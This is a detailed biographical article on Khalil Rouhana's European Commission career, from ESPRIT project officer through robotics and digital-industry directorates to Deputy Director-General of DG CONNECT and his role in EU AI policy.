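# Khalil Rouhana's career at the European Commission, from research programmes to Deputy Director-General of DG CONNECT

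## Engineering career and first posts in EU research programmes, to 2011

Khalil Rouhana, a French engineer, joined the European Commission in 1992 and became Deputy Director-General of DG CONNECT, its digital department, in December 2016. The Commission is the EU's executive body, which proposes laws, runs spending programmes and enforces EU rules. Rouhana spent his first nineteen years there working on programmes that funded computing research, at first as an official overseeing individual projects and later as head of the unit that planned what to fund.

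### The Commission's ranks

Commissioners, whom the member states nominate, hold the political power and adopt the Commission's proposals together. Officials work under them in departments called Directorates-General (DGs). A Director-General runs each DG and answers to a commissioner. Each DG is divided into directorates, and each directorate into units. A project officer works inside a unit and manages a set of research contracts. The head of unit, with a deputy, decides how a small team divides its work and which drafts go to senior officials. A director sets priorities across several units, and a Deputy Director-General does so across several directorates. The European Commission's *Directorate A, Components & Systems*, a guide to a directorate that Rouhana later headed, describes a unit that worked only on photonics, the technology of light.

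Posts with similar titles can involve different work. When Zoran Stančič became Deputy Director-General of Rouhana's department in 2009, his job was to help the Director-General promote international research cooperation and to represent the Commission in negotiations, according to Science|Business' *Commission appoints Stancic as Deputy DG* (2009).

Many senior officials spend time in a cabinet, a commissioner's private office. The European Commission's CV for the official who became its Director-General for competition in April 2026 lists posts as head of unit, director and Deputy Director-General, as well as almost six years in the Commission president's cabinet. Kerstin Jorna and Simon Mordue, whose promotions the Commission announced with Rouhana's in 2016, had both worked in cabinets, Jorna for more than ten years. Parlementaire Monitor's *European Commission appoints new Deputy Directors-General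 to three of its departments* (2016), which carries the announcement, lists no cabinet post for Rouhana, who rose through technology posts alone.

### Before Brussels

Public information about Rouhana's life before 1992 comes from short speaker biographies. The fullest is *Khalil Rouhana*, on the website of Europeana, the EU-backed digital culture platform. According to that biography, he has a master's degree in electrical and electronic engineering from the École Supérieure d'Électricité (Supélec), a French engineering school. He first worked as a research and development engineer in aeronautics. He also spent time at "the French University in Beirut" (the biography's name for it) and set up his own engineering firm. Before joining the Commission, he spent five years directing an institute and school of engineering in France. The school was a grande école, a selective college separate from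 the ordinary French universities.

The biographies do not name the school or the company, and they give only one date for these years, 1992. If his five years as director ended with the move in 1992, he became head of the school in about 1987.

The three profiles also disagree about his degrees. *Khalil Rouhana*, from the embedded computing industry association ARTEMIS-IA, credits him with two master's degrees in electrical and electronic engineering but names no school. Europeana and the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* mention one, from Supélec. The agreement between these two is weak evidence, because all three texts match almost word for word on his early career and probably share a source. The ARTEMIS-IA version is the oldest, judging by the job title it gives him, so a later editor may have cut the second degree to save space or corrected a mistake. For the same reason,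 the three profiles count as only one source for the details about aeronautics, Beirut and the company.

Either way, a man who had run a school and started a company entered the Commission near the bottom of its ladder.

### ESPRIT and the work of a project officer

His first post was in ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology, which ran in phases from 1983 to 1998. ESPRIT paid companies, universities and research institutes to do joint computing research and move the results into industry. When Rouhana arrived, ESPRIT was part of DG XIII, the European Commission's department for information technologies and telecommunications, which published *ESPRIT Results and progress 1991/92*. The programme later moved to DG III, the industry department.

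He worked on high performance computing and on future and emerging technologies. High performance computing then mainly meant machines in which many processors work on one problem in parallel. *Call for Participation (Esprit Event HPCN)* (Jones, 1993) gives the programme of a meeting that ESPRIT's high-performance computing division held in Munich in June 1993. Of the twelve projects listed, four dealt with machines and operating systems, four were building compilers and other programming tools, and four moved existing software onto parallel machines or measured how well it ran. This mix reflects how hard such machines are to program. Horst Forster, the head of the division, opened the day and closed it with a talk on future plans. Rouhana does not appear on the programme, which is unsurprising for an official about a year into the job.

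Perrott and Upstill, in *Workshop 23 ESPRIT Projects*, named parallel computing as one of the areas that had gained substantially from ESPRIT money. Some of this money funded HPCnet, a network of 15 founder members in eight countries that introduced companies to publicly funded experts and had received Commission funding since July 1994 (Hempel, 1995, *HPCnet*). CORDIS, the Commission's research information service, reported that five groups of computer users and suppliers formed in late 1993 and early 1994 to advise the Commission on the field. The field also included research on clearing landmines, for which help was sought in a tender that CORDIS summarised in *Technical and scientific support to the HPCN domain of the ESPRIT programme*.

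Future and emerging technologies covered research too early or too risky for a company to pay for. The Commission later described the scheme as a "pathfinder to radically new information technologies" in *Moving the ICT frontiers* (2009). ESPRIT's own strand for such work seems to have been called long-term research. ERCIM, a consortium of European computing institutes, reported in *Long Term Research in ESPRIT in the Perspective of the 5th Framework* that many researchers felt the strand was becoming steadily more short-term.

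A project officer's work follows the life of a grant. The Commission publishes a call for proposals, which sets out the research it wants, the budget and a deadline. Companies and universities apply in groups. Officials reject the ineligible applications and recruit independent experts to score the rest. The Commission then ranks the proposals that pass the experts' thresholds and funds them in order until the budget runs out.

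Most applicants for EU research funding are unsuccessful. In the first 1999 call of the programme that replaced ESPRIT, applicants submitted more than 2,500 proposals and requested over €5.3 billion, according to the *IST Workprogramme 2000*. The Commission selected 550 of them and had about €920 million to spend, or roughly €1.7 million a project. Bursi, a Commission project officer, reported that a later call in the social sciences drew 531 proposals, of which 44 were ineligible. The remaining 487 were read by 169 experts, who judged that 269 passed every threshold. The Commission considered only 65 of these, about a quarter, for funding and put 24 more on a reserve list.

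The officer then negotiates the work plan, the partners' roles and the costs with each winning group, and the result becomes a contract. Until the project ends, the officer reads its reports, arranges reviews by outside experts, checks that the promised results have arrived before the next payment, and sometimes asks for a change of course. An officer therefore has limited say over who wins and rather more over what the winners do. The two areas would have tested an officer's judgement differently. A team that promises a faster compiler can run a benchmark, but a team with a speculative idea may have nothing to measure for years, and the officer has to decide whether a failure was informative.

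Rouhana's biographies name none of the projects he handled, so his own effect on European computing research in the 1990s is impossible to trace.

### The ICT research strategy unit

In 1999 a broader programme, Information Society Technologies (IST), replaced ESPRIT. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 25 January 1999 adopting a specific programme* (1999) set aside €3.6 billion for it up to the end of 2002. Also in 1999, Rouhana got his first management job, as deputy head of the unit for strategy in ICT (information and communication technologies) research. According to Parlementaire Monitor, he became its head two years later. The unit belonged to DG INFSO, the information society department that became DG CONNECT in 2012.

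ESPRIT and IST were each part of a framework programme, the multi-year plan through which the EU funds research. The Commission drafts the plan, and the European Parliament and Council adopt it. They adopted the Seventh Framework Programme (FP7), for 2007 to 2013, in *Decision No 1982/2006/EC* (2006). Before that, the Commission had to cut its plans to fit a smaller EU budget, as it explained in its *Revised proposal* (2006). ICT still received about €9.1 billion of the €32.3 billion for collaborative research, according to Glinos in *Introduction to FP7 and the ICT Workprogramme 2007-2008*, and ERCIM News' *ERCIM at IST 2006* called it the largest single item in FP7. A head of unit could supply arguments for a figure like that, but governments and Parliament settled it.

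A strategy unit has more influence one level down, on the work programme, which the Commission rewrites every year or two. This document divides the total budget among specific research objectives and sets the dates of the calls. The Commission said it drew its priorities for the 2007-08 edition from a committee of member-state representatives, an outside advisory group, industry-led technology platforms and a series of workshops. A strategy unit helps reduce such advice to a list short enough to fund. The objectives for 2005-06, which CORDIS's *FP6 IST* describes as an update for a changing research environment, were set while Rouhana was in charge of the unit.

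Rouhana described two large trends to Finnish ICT experts on 26 May 2004, when he was still acting head. Emerging economies had begun to compete with Europe, the US and Japan on quality as well as cost, and systems were becoming so complex that engineers had to combine several disciplines. A €258 million call that June would therefore encourage ICT projects that drew on fields such as nanotechnology and biotechnology, and would help the EU's new member states take part. Two or three more calls, worth €1.9 billion, were in preparation. Times Higher Education's *FP7 will address new global paradigms, says Acting Head of Unit* (2004) reports the talk in detail.

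He said too many people were wasting their time on proposals that failed, so he wanted narrower calls. He also said of small firms, "We lost them in the first two calls." He wanted them to make up 18 to 20 per cent of participants, working alongside research institutes and larger companies rather than in "ghettos" of their own.

The audience objected to one of his plans for FP7. He expected the programme to give individual research teams grants for basic research, based on excellence alone and not on what each country had paid in. Olli Martikainen, a professor at the University of Oulu, replied that funding basic research in universities would not by itself help industry, because ICT does not advance in a straight line from laboratory to product. Pekka Silvennoinen of VTT, Finland's technical research centre, accepted basic research as long as the programme did not isolate it from other work.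 Kari Tilli of the Finnish technology agency TEKES preferred research that produces patents. The critics had a point about ICT, but Rouhana had presented the grants as one of five strands, alongside partnerships between the public sector and industry. The grants came through the European Research Council, which he had mentioned as a possibility and which opened in 2007. Many people had campaigned for it, and the talk is evidence only that he backed the idea in public.

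His unit also handled the ICT Policy Support Programme, a smaller scheme for getting existing technology into use, which had about €730 million (Rouhana, 2010, *ICT Policy Support Programme in CIP*). His slides for its first call, *ICT Policy Support Programme WP2007* (2007), are the clearest record of how he thought a work programme should be put together. The starting points were the law behind the scheme, existing EU policy, advice from national experts and the results of earlier programmes. A theme then had to pass several tests, including whether it needed EU money at all and whether the people concerned were ready to act.

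Under these tests, the programme would mostly limit itself to raising awareness and sharing experience in the private sector, because large companies already knew what ICT could do for them. Most of the money went to public services, where national systems were incompatible and no country could fix that alone. Rouhana's indicative budget allocated €24 million to online government, €15 million to accessibility and ageing and €12 million to health. The projects included making one country's electronic identities and medical prescriptions work in another. The call opened at the end of May 2007 and closed on 23 October, with contracts to follow in 2008.

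By the end of Rouhana's time in the unit, the debate had widened from how to run research programmes to how much Europe spent on research. In March 2009 the Commission published *A Strategy for ICT R&D and Innovation in Europe*. According to CORDIS's *Europe must raise its game to become world leader in ICTs*, the Commission called on Europe to double its research investment, attract more skilled workers and remove barriers to business growth. The strategy dealt with his unit's subject, but the Commission issues such papers in its own name, so Rouhana's part in drafting it is unknown.

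He made much the same case in *EU ICT Research & Innovation Policy Context*, a set of slides from after May 2010. Europe was the world's largest ICT market, with about 34 per cent of the total, but produced only 23 per cent of the value added. European ICT companies spent about €34 billion a year on research, against €74 billion in the US. The widest gap was in pre-commercial procurement, in which a public body pays companies to develop something not yet on the market. Europe spent under €1 billion on this, and the US over €10 billion. Europe had produced no major new ICT company in twenty years, and Rouhana thought starting a business was less of an obstacle than growing one across fragmented national markets.

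Some of the data behind the comparison were several years old by then, but the gap was large enough to remain even after substantial corrections. It is less clear whether public money could close it. Under the proposal in the slides, the EU's ICT research budget would keep growing by 20 per cent a year, doubling in about four years, and member states would double their own spending in a way that drew in an equal amount from companies. The Commission had no power to force member states to do this. Rouhana combined the extra research money with demand-side measures, such as public purchasing and common standards, which brought the plan closer to what Martikainen had argued in 2004 than research grants alone would have. In 2011 the Commission made him a director.

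## Director posts in digital content, components and digital industry, 2011 to 2016

The Commission appointed Rouhana Director for Digital Content and Cognitive Systems in 2011. He then became Director for Components and Systems and, for a few months in 2016, Director for Digital Industry. He came from the ICT research strategy unit, where he had become deputy head in 2002 and head in 2004, according to Parlementaire Monitor.

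Rouhana's three director posts had quite different titles, but in each one his staff funded research on robots and on software that perceives, reasons and learns. The Commission called this field "cognitive systems" in 2011, and by 2016 one of his units had "AI" in its name.

### When he held each post

Rouhana was already writing as a director in *ICT and Cultural Heritage* in July 2011. A draft organisation chart from the European Commission (2012), dated 17 April, lists him as head of Components and Systems, a directorate that did not exist yet. It was part of the new DG CONNECT, which replaced DG INFSO on 1 July 2012, according to *The Commission changes*, a notice from ENISA, the EU's network security agency. Cencioni (2012), a Commission official working on language technologies, still used the old directorate's name on slides for an event in Brussels on 19 to 21 June. Rouhana therefore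 most likely took over Components and Systems on 1 July 2012.

Rouhana's title next changed, from Components and Systems to Digital Industry, sometime between April and early September 2016, most likely on 1 July. He still had the old title in an article for Confrontations Europe (2016), written in April and published in July. DG CONNECT reorganised again on 1 July, according to *Reorganisation of DG CNCT as from 1 July 2016*, a notice from EPoSS, an industry group for smart systems. By 9 September, one of the department's units was using the Digital Industry name.

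Rouhana's move from Components and Systems to Digital Industry may have been a small one, since both were Directorate A and covered most of the same technologies. The European Commission (2016) announced his promotion to Deputy Director-General on 22 November, and Europeana gives 1 December as his first day. If these dates are right, he spent four years in Components and Systems and five months in Digital Industry.

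### Digital content and cognitive systems

The content side of his first directorate dealt largely with the Europeana platform. At an information day in March 2011, officials explained how to apply for money from the ICT Policy Support Programme for e-learning projects and for collecting and digitising material for Europeana (European Commission, *Information Day on the 2011 Call for Proposals*, 2011).

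In his July article, Rouhana wrote that Europeana gave access to more than 19 million objects from over 1,500 institutions, and would reach 30 million by 2015. A recent estimate had put the cost of digitising all of Europe's cultural heritage at €100 billion. He thought public money could not cover this and wanted private companies to invest as well. The Commission spent about €100 million a year on technology for digital content and heritage, which paid for research on tools such as software for building 3D models of whole cities. He also described a proposed law on orphan works, which are works still in copyright whose owners nobody can find, but the article does not show that he helped to draft it.

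Computer vision, cognitive systems and searching by meaning were among the technologies on his list. Hans-Georg Stork, an official in the unit for cognitive systems and robotics, had explained cognitive systems in ERCIM News' *Intelligent and Cognitive Systems* (2011). A robot that works near people keeps meeting situations its designers did not foresee. To cope, it has to find patterns in its sensor data, reason about them and learn from them. By January 2011 the Commission had concluded, or was about to conclude, 75 grants for such work under FP7. Some teams studied how machines recognise objects, plan and learn, and others studied how robots grasp things or navigate. Stork expected the teams to publish benchmarks where they could, since such research never reaches a final result.

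The directorate also worked on language. Cencioni described the aim as teaching computers to process written and spoken language, "if not to understand" it, in a Union with 23 official languages.

All of this would now count as AI. But Rouhana inherited much of the portfolio, since most of the 75 grants were already in place when Stork was writing, in the year of Rouhana's appointment.

### Components and Systems

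In the 2012 reorganisation, Europeana moved to another directorate, Media and Data, and Rouhana's new directorate received a Luxembourg-based unit for robotics and cognitive systems. His three other technical units covered photonics, electronic components (including circuits with nanometre-scale parts), and advanced computing and embedded systems, such as the computers inside cars and factory machines.

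These units funded technology and regulated little. According to the European Commission's guide to the new department, the directorate was to follow a technology from its beginnings to industrial production. Besides research grants, it could use common standards, pre-commercial procurement and pilot lines, small production lines for testing whether a new process will work in a factory.

The directorate also led DG CONNECT's work on Leadership in Enabling and Industrial Technologies (LEIT), a strand of Horizon 2020, the research programme for 2014 to 2020. Other directorates led on basic science and on social problems such as health, and a fourth coordinated the department's position on the whole programme. *Robotics in the EU programme* (Huet, 2016) lists six headings for the ICT work: components and systems, next-generation computing, the future internet, content technologies, robotics,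 and key enabling technologies. Two of these, the future internet and content, matched the work of other directorates, so leading on LEIT must have involved a good deal of coordinating plans that Rouhana did not control.

His components unit had the job of setting up ECSEL, a new electronics partnership that built on two earlier ones, ENIAC and ARTEMIS. ECSEL was a joint undertaking, which is a partnership with its own legal body. The European Commission's *Digitising European Industry* (2016) puts its funding for 2014 to 2020 at €1.2 billion from the EU, €1.2 billion from member states and up to €5 billion from companies. Much of its appeal was that it was large enough to pay for pilot lines, which are too expensive for an ordinary research grant.

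### How the robotics partnership worked

SPARC was a public-private partnership in robotics, under a contract between the Commission and euRobotics, an association of companies, universities and research institutes.

Huet, the deputy head of the robotics unit, gave three reasons for the partnership: too few research results were turning into products, companies did not know what researchers could offer them, and researchers could have learned more from the people who would use the robots. Bourillon (2015), in *SPARC*, dated the idea's adoption to early 2012, a few months before Components and Systems existed. The two sides signed the contract on 17 December 2013 and launched SPARC at a trade fair in Munich on 3 June 2014.

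The Commission promised €700 million up to 2020, and industry was to invest €2.1 billion, according to euRobotics' *€2.8 billion to strengthen EU lead in robotics* (2014). Robohub's *EU launches world's largest civilian robotics programme* (2014) says euRobotics itself would invest the €2.1 billion, which cannot be right. *SPARC The Road to Robotics* (Haass, 2015) gives the association's membership fees as €950 to €15,000, so even if all 205 members had paid the top rate, the total would have been about €3 million. The €2.1 billion must mean what companies would spend on their own robotics work, some of which they would probably have done anyway.

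Suggestions for funding topics came from the members of euRobotics. Haass, its secretary-general, described about 25 topic groups, on subjects from farming and surgery to artificial intelligence and ethics. The groups maintained a general research agenda and a more technical roadmap, which they used to draft suggestions for calls. The association's general assembly passed its recommendations for 2016 and 2017 on 9 December 2014.

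The Commission then decided what to fund, adopted the work programme and issued the calls. It chose the winners with help from independent experts. Huet told French applicants in July 2016 that the private side had no part in evaluating proposals and that members got no preference.

So an applicant could help choose the topics for funding, although it could not evaluate its own proposal. Huet openly presented this chance to shape future funding as a benefit of joining. In September 2014, 125 of the 205 members were research organisations, which could suggest a topic one year and apply for money under it the next. There is a decent argument for the arrangement, because the people who know which problems are ready for research tend to be those working on them. Whether it gave members too much influence depends on how often officials rejected their suggestions.

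The first call closed on 23 April 2014, six weeks before the launch. It had a budget of €74 million, gave priority to manufacturing, agriculture, civil uses and commercial services, and led to 17 projects. A second call, worth €80 million, favoured healthcare, consumer robots and transport. Projects funded by the two calls included a greenhouse harvester, a floor-washing robot and a machine to help fire brigades see through smoke.

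Rouhana's directorate was responsible for the SPARC partnership, but his own part in creating it is unclear. The launch announcements quote Neelie Kroes, the commissioner for digital policy, and Bernd Liepert, the president of euRobotics. Kroes argued that "Europe needs to be a producer and not merely a consumer of robots." SPARC did not outlast Horizon 2020. According to *Opportunités de financement Europe*, a set of slides from the French AI association (AfIA), a single partnership covered AI, data and robotics under the next research programme.

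### The slides with Yves Paindaveine

Rouhana argued for the spending in a presentation he gave with Yves Paindaveine, a colleague at DG CONNECT. Their slides are undated, but they mention a call that closed in April 2015 and advertise a robot contest for that September. The French education ministry's website also holds Bourillon's slides, dated Paris, 23 June 2015, and Burgueño Arjona's *Journée d'information PPP et appels à projet 2016/2017*, which quotes a speech from 18 June. All three presentations appear to come from the same information day, so Rouhana probably gave his on 23 June 2015.

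Rouhana and Paindaveine argued in *EU Funding Priorities in robotics in Horizon 2020* that every industry would need robots to stay competitive, particularly as its workforce aged. Robots would also help with healthcare and the environment, and they mattered for security because many had both civilian and military uses. The market was growing by more than 10 per cent a year. Autonomous systems, machines that act without constant human control, were also changing the computing and car industries.

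Rouhana and Paindaveine thought Europe had difficulty turning good robotics research into sales. It was strong in robots for factories and professional users and needed to move into newer markets such as homes, surgery and care for the elderly. FP7 had put more than €550 million into robotics, and companies' share of the participants had risen from 15 per cent in 2007 to about 30 per cent in 2013. This was real progress in getting companies to take part, but it does not show that they sold more robots.

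They also repeated SPARC's main target, which was for European suppliers to have 42 per cent of a world market of about €62 billion by 2020, up from 35 per cent of €22 billion in 2011. Bourillon presented the forecasts behind the target. Without the partnership, Europe would have 28 per cent of a €50 billion market in 2020, or about €14 billion in sales, compared with about €26 billion with it.

This comparison overstates the partnership's effect. Bourillon's figures without SPARC assume conservative growth in the world market, while those with it assume optimistic growth, so some of the extra €12 billion comes from the more optimistic forecast. European grants of around €100 million a year could hardly have increased worldwide robot sales by €12 billion. The target was a reasonable ambition, but it is poor evidence of what the grants would achieve.

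Most of the presentation is about money. Legislation appears as something to use "when needed/mandated", and liability is one of the examples.

### Digitising European industry

Liability came up again in the strategy for digitising European industry, which the European Commission published on 19 April 2016. Its aim was for any company, whatever its size, sector or region, to be able to use digital technology. In his April article, Rouhana wrote that less than 2 per cent of small and medium-sized firms used advanced digital technologies. Two years before the Commission had an AI strategy, he put artificial intelligence at the centre of the change, along with big data and connected devices. He counted robotics, machine learning and self-driving vehicles as part of artificial intelligence.

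The headline figure was nearly €50 billion of public and private investment over five years. About €35 billion of this covered activities already planned under EU programmes, along with national public and private efforts. Another €10 billion was for first production facilities, and up to €5 billion was regional money for digital innovation hubs, where firms can test a technology before buying it. The Commission intended to put €500 million of Horizon 2020 money into the hubs. Nearly everything else depended on governments and companies, which the Commission could only encourage to invest.

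The legal questions were newer. In January 2016 Günther Oettinger, the commissioner for the digital economy, held a meeting about legal obstacles to automation in factories. techUK's *European Commission announces ‘Digitising Industry’ strategy for April 2016* (2016) lists four open issues:

- who is liable for what an autonomous machine does
- whether product safety rules suit machines that work next to people
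- how to protect people and businesses from faulty software
- how data protection rules apply to data from the automatic monitoring of work

Existing law assumed that a person or company was ultimately responsible for a machine. If a self-driving car makes its own decisions, it is harder to say whether the owner, the manufacturer or whoever wrote the software should be responsible. The April strategy committed the Commission only to exploring the rules on safety and liability. Rouhana was just as careful, writing that the EU should "closely analyse" what to do about liability, security and the ownership of data.

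When his directorate became Digital Industry, it took on the coordination of this strategy. According to the European Internet Forum, it also "follows" the legal issues and the effects of automation on work. It seems to have monitored the legal issues rather than led on them, since the Commission planned to deal with liability in a separate initiative on the data economy. According to the provisional programme, *Session d'information sur les appels à projets 2017* (2016), the robotics unit was called Robotics and AI by 7 July, when Huet spoke in Paris at an event that Rouhana was due to open.

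The European Commission's *Roundtable on Digitising European Industry with Commissioner Oettinger* (2016) contains the clearest view of Rouhana's role, in the agenda for a meeting on 20 September. About 80 people from governments, industry and trade unions were to attend. Oettinger and the Director-General, Roberto Viola, were to open the meeting with a session on political aims. After the break, Rouhana had two ten-minute slots, shared with directors from other departments, on getting digital technology into every sector and on partnerships and large-scale trials. In the background notes, officials warned that finding the right balance on the liability and safety of AI-based systems would be as hard as securing the funding. Working groups on Rouhana's two subjects were to meet in October, about six weeks before he left the directorate.

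## Deputy Director-General of DG CONNECT and the artificial intelligence portfolio, from 2016

At the end of 2016 Rouhana became a deputy to Roberto Viola, the Director-General of DG CONNECT. By June 2019 he was listed on a major conference's programme to represent the Commission on AI policy. His job covered much more than AI, though, and the officials most closely linked to the EU's AI strategy and its later AI law held posts below his.

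### The appointment

The European Commission (2016) announced three promotions on 22 November. Mordue was to move on 1 December and Jorna on 16 December, but the timing of Rouhana's move was "yet to be determined", according to the press release reproduced by Parlementaire Monitor. If Europeana is right that he started on 1 December, the Commission settled the date within nine days, which is plausible for a promotion within his own department.

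Viola had run DG CONNECT since 2015 (Armangau, *AI needs no more rules, says EU Commission tech chief*, Euronews, 2024). Before that, he was its deputy head for three years. From 2005 to 2012, he was secretary general of AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator (European Commission, *Roberto Viola*, 2025).

The other deputy, Claire Bury, had arrived on 1 January 2016. She started at the Commission in its Legal Service, worked in the cabinets of two commissioners and then held management posts in the internal market department, according to the European Commission's *Commission strengthens top management*. The announcement of her move does not list her new duties. Their careers suggest that she took more of the department's legislation and Rouhana more of its spending, but this is a guess.

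### How AI entered his duties

According to the November press release, Rouhana would be in charge of the "overall strategic orientation and management" of DG CONNECT, concentrating on research funding, digital industry and helping public services go digital. That remit is very broad for a deputy, since Viola ran the department, so the three subjects are probably a better guide to Rouhana's work. He had already worked on all of them.

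AI is not on that list. Europeana's later profile of him lists the same three subjects, in slightly different words, plus cybersecurity and AI. The profile is undated, so the two additions could have come at any point in his time as deputy.

Funding for AI research was part of his job from the start. The Digital Industry directorate paid for research in "robotics and AI", according to the European Internet Forum, and he kept responsibility for digital industry when he was promoted. AI policy beyond research funding came later. By September 2018 the department had a Director for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry, Lucilla Sioli, who used that title in *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI*.

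Sioli's directorate was almost certainly Rouhana's old one with a new name. Its mission was to ensure that "any industry in any sector in Europe" could make the best use of digital innovations, according to the OECD's *Lucilla Sioli*. The European Internet Forum's profile of Rouhana describes his directorate, Digital Industry, in nearly the same words. Both directorates coordinated the strategy for digitising industry and funded photonics, embedded software, robotics and AI. The unit numbering is also consistent with this, since Rouhana had led Directorate A and Kilian Gross, the head of unit for AI policy, ran unit A/2. The main difference is that Sioli was also responsible for developing AI policy.

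AI policy therefore became a named part of the directorate's work between December 2016 and September 2018, perhaps around the time of the AI strategy in April 2018. The Commission gave it to people already funding robots and helping manufacturers go digital. Gross's unit managed research projects and was setting up the network of digital innovation hubs, according to ITIF's *Kilian Gross*. It also wrote the Coordinated Plan on AI, which set out joint work by the Commission and the member states.

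Sioli probably reported to Rouhana, because both of the subjects in her title were among his duties.

### The 2018 strategy and the expert group

The Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. The Commission planned to raise its own spending on AI by about 70 per cent, to €1.5 billion by 2020, according to Silicon UK's *EU Calls For €20bn Artificial Intelligence Cash Injection*. It expected this to bring in another €2.5 billion from existing public-private partnerships in fields such as big data and robotics. It aimed for total public and private investment of €20 billion by the end of 2020.

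That left about €16 billion for national governments and companies to find. European companies had invested only €2.4 billion to €3.2 billion in AI in 2016, against about €10 billion in Asia. Some of the partnership money may not have been new, since the robotics industry had already promised €2.1 billion under SPARC. The Commission controlled only a small part of the money in the strategy's headline figure, a weakness the strategy shared with the 2016 plan for digitising industry.

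Rouhana's part in writing the strategy is unknown. Viola discussed it with the European Parliament's industry committee on 16 May 2018. He told the committee that his department planned no AI legislation before the Commission's term ended in autumn 2019, Agence Europe reported.

In the meantime the Commission asked outsiders for advice. It had invited applications for a High-Level Expert Group on AI on 9 March, received nearly 500 and chose 52 people from universities, business and civil society. The European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) lists the group's two tasks as drafting ethics guidelines and recommending policies and investments. On 14 June the Commission named the experts and opened the European AI Alliance, an online forum that anyone interested in AI could join. Members could comment on the experts' drafts, and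 the experts were to take these comments into account.

The group first met on 27 June 2018. Pekka Ala-Pietilä became its chair, and the members split into two working groups, one on ethics and one on policy and investment. Before a workshop on 20 September, the Commission asked the Alliance for views on five topics, including transparency, infrastructure and how companies adopt AI. It received only 40 replies, although the forum was open to all of Europe. Sioli passed them to the experts and thought one proposal, a European certification scheme for AI, was worth exploring.

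Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for the digital economy, spoke for the Commission when it launched the group and the Alliance, and Sioli wrote to Alliance members about the workshop. Neither account mentions Rouhana. He may have supervised the work, but no public evidence connects him with the choice of experts or what they wrote.

### The AI Alliance Assembly

A year later, Rouhana had a clear public role at the first European AI Alliance Assembly in Brussels on 26 June 2019. According to the invitation from the European Commission (2019), the expert group used the event to present its policy and investment recommendations and start a trial of its ethics guidelines.

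The European Commission's *Programme* for the day lists Rouhana twice. He was the only Commission panellist on the third panel, about international governance of AI, alongside speakers from the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe and an expert-group member from the engineering body IEEE. He was also to give the "wrap-up and conclusions" at the end of the day. If the times in the programme run in the usual order for a conference, the panel began at 14:00 and the closing session at 16:45.

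Before he closed the event, four parallel workshops covered competitiveness, skills and research, the social and environmental effects of AI, and its legal framework. The organisers called the last of these "50 shades of (self?)-regulation", which suggests how open the question of a law still was. The Commission intended to use the discussions in later policy, so as closing speaker he had some influence over which points people remembered. The programme, written beforehand, does not record what he concluded.

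Commissioner Gabriel opened the Assembly and Rouhana closed it, which is the best evidence that he was the senior official for AI below Viola by mid-2019.

### From the White Paper to a promised law

Ursula von der Leyen, whose Commission took office in December 2019, had promised AI legislation within her first hundred days. On 19 February 2020, the Commission instead published a White Paper, which sets out ideas for comment before a law is proposed. *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper* (2020), from the Irish think tank IIEA, notes the difference but still calls the Commission's paper a bold step. The IIEA argued that rules could speed up the use of AI in risky fields, because without them hospitals and carmakers might be slow to adopt systems that are safer than people. The public could comment on the White Paper until 14 June 2020.

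The White Paper concentrated on "high-risk" uses of AI. A use would generally count as high-risk only if it was both risky in itself and in a risky sector, such as healthcare or transport. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor, questioned the Commission's reliance on sectors at the second AI Alliance Assembly, held online on 9 October 2020. She distinguished between a physical and a social dimension of AI, according to the University of Vienna's *2nd European AI Alliance Assembly*. Her objection seems right, at least for social harms. A surgical robot is dangerous because of where it works, but software can sort people unfairly in any industry.

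A few weeks later, Rouhana gave a keynote at the European Big Data Value Forum, which the German AI research centre DFKI hosted in Berlin from 3 to 5 November 2020, with the audience online. DFKI's summary of the speech, *Building a strong European Data and AI Ecosystem*, is the best record of what he himself said about AI as deputy.

Rouhana called data and AI key priorities for the Commission and described three measures:

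- a Data Governance Act, expected in early 2021, to help data move between member states and to let people store and process it in the EU in a way they could trust
- at least €1.2 billion for common "data spaces", in which organisations could share data on health, transport, mobility, energy, the environment and industry
- a legal framework for trustworthy, "citizen centric" AI, also due in early 2021, based on the White Paper and the public debate about it

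The measures depend on one another. Many AI systems learn from large amounts of data, and much of the useful data belongs to hospitals, factories and public bodies that have good reasons not to share it. Clear rules might make them more willing, and the data spaces would give them a place to share it. The €1.2 billion was well above the €700 million the Commission had promised for robotics under SPARC.

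The White Paper was a European Commission publication, but DFKI's summary credits it to the High-Level Expert Group, whose work came before it. It is unclear whether Rouhana or the writer of the summary made the mistake.

Rouhana, who had been cautious about new legal rules in 2016, was now giving a date for an AI law. This does not show that he had changed his mind, since von der Leyen had decided to legislate and a Deputy Director-General speaks at conferences to explain the Commission's plans.

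The audience had an interest in the funding. The Commission organised the forum with the Big Data Value Association (BDVA), an industry-led body with more than 200 members. In September 2020 BDVA, euRobotics and three AI research associations had published the third version of a research agenda for a proposed partnership on AI, data and robotics. As with SPARC, potential applicants were helping to choose the topics. Rouhana had addressed both innovation and regulation, and another keynote speaker, Thomas Jarzombek of the German government, warned that "Europe must be an innovator not only a regulator."

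The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a little later than he had forecast. It would ban some uses of AI and create a European database and record-keeping duties for high-risk systems. Smuha (2021), in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, welcomed these additions and found the proposal's risk categories more refined than the White Paper's, but wanted the public to have stronger rights to take part and obtain information.

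Gross's unit was assigned to prepare the proposal, according to ITIF. Sioli was responsible for AI policy, including the Act, according to a later conference profile, *Lucilla Sioli*. Rouhana's known connection with the Act is that he announced the plan in November 2020. He was probably senior to both while they worked on it, but there is no evidence of what he contributed to the text, or that he was still in office when the Commission adopted it.

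### Departure and the present deputies

The November 2020 keynote is Rouhana's last known appearance as Deputy Director-General. It is unclear when or why he left, or what he did next.

Thomas Skordas became acting Deputy Director-General in April 2021 and took the post permanently in May 2022, according to Falling Walls' *Thomas Skordas*. An acting appointment usually means the post is vacant, so Rouhana may have left between November and April. But Rouhana was not the department's only deputy, and the profile does not name Skordas's predecessor.

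Skordas and Rouhana had similar careers. Skordas has a doctorate in computer science and worked on EU-funded projects in information technology and robotics in France before he joined the Commission in 1995 as a research programme officer. He was head of the photonics unit from 2009 to 2014, according to the Delphi Economic Forum's *Thomas Skordas*. That unit was part of Components and Systems from 2012, so he must have worked under Rouhana for about two years. This background makes him a natural successor to Rouhana but does not prove that he succeeded him.

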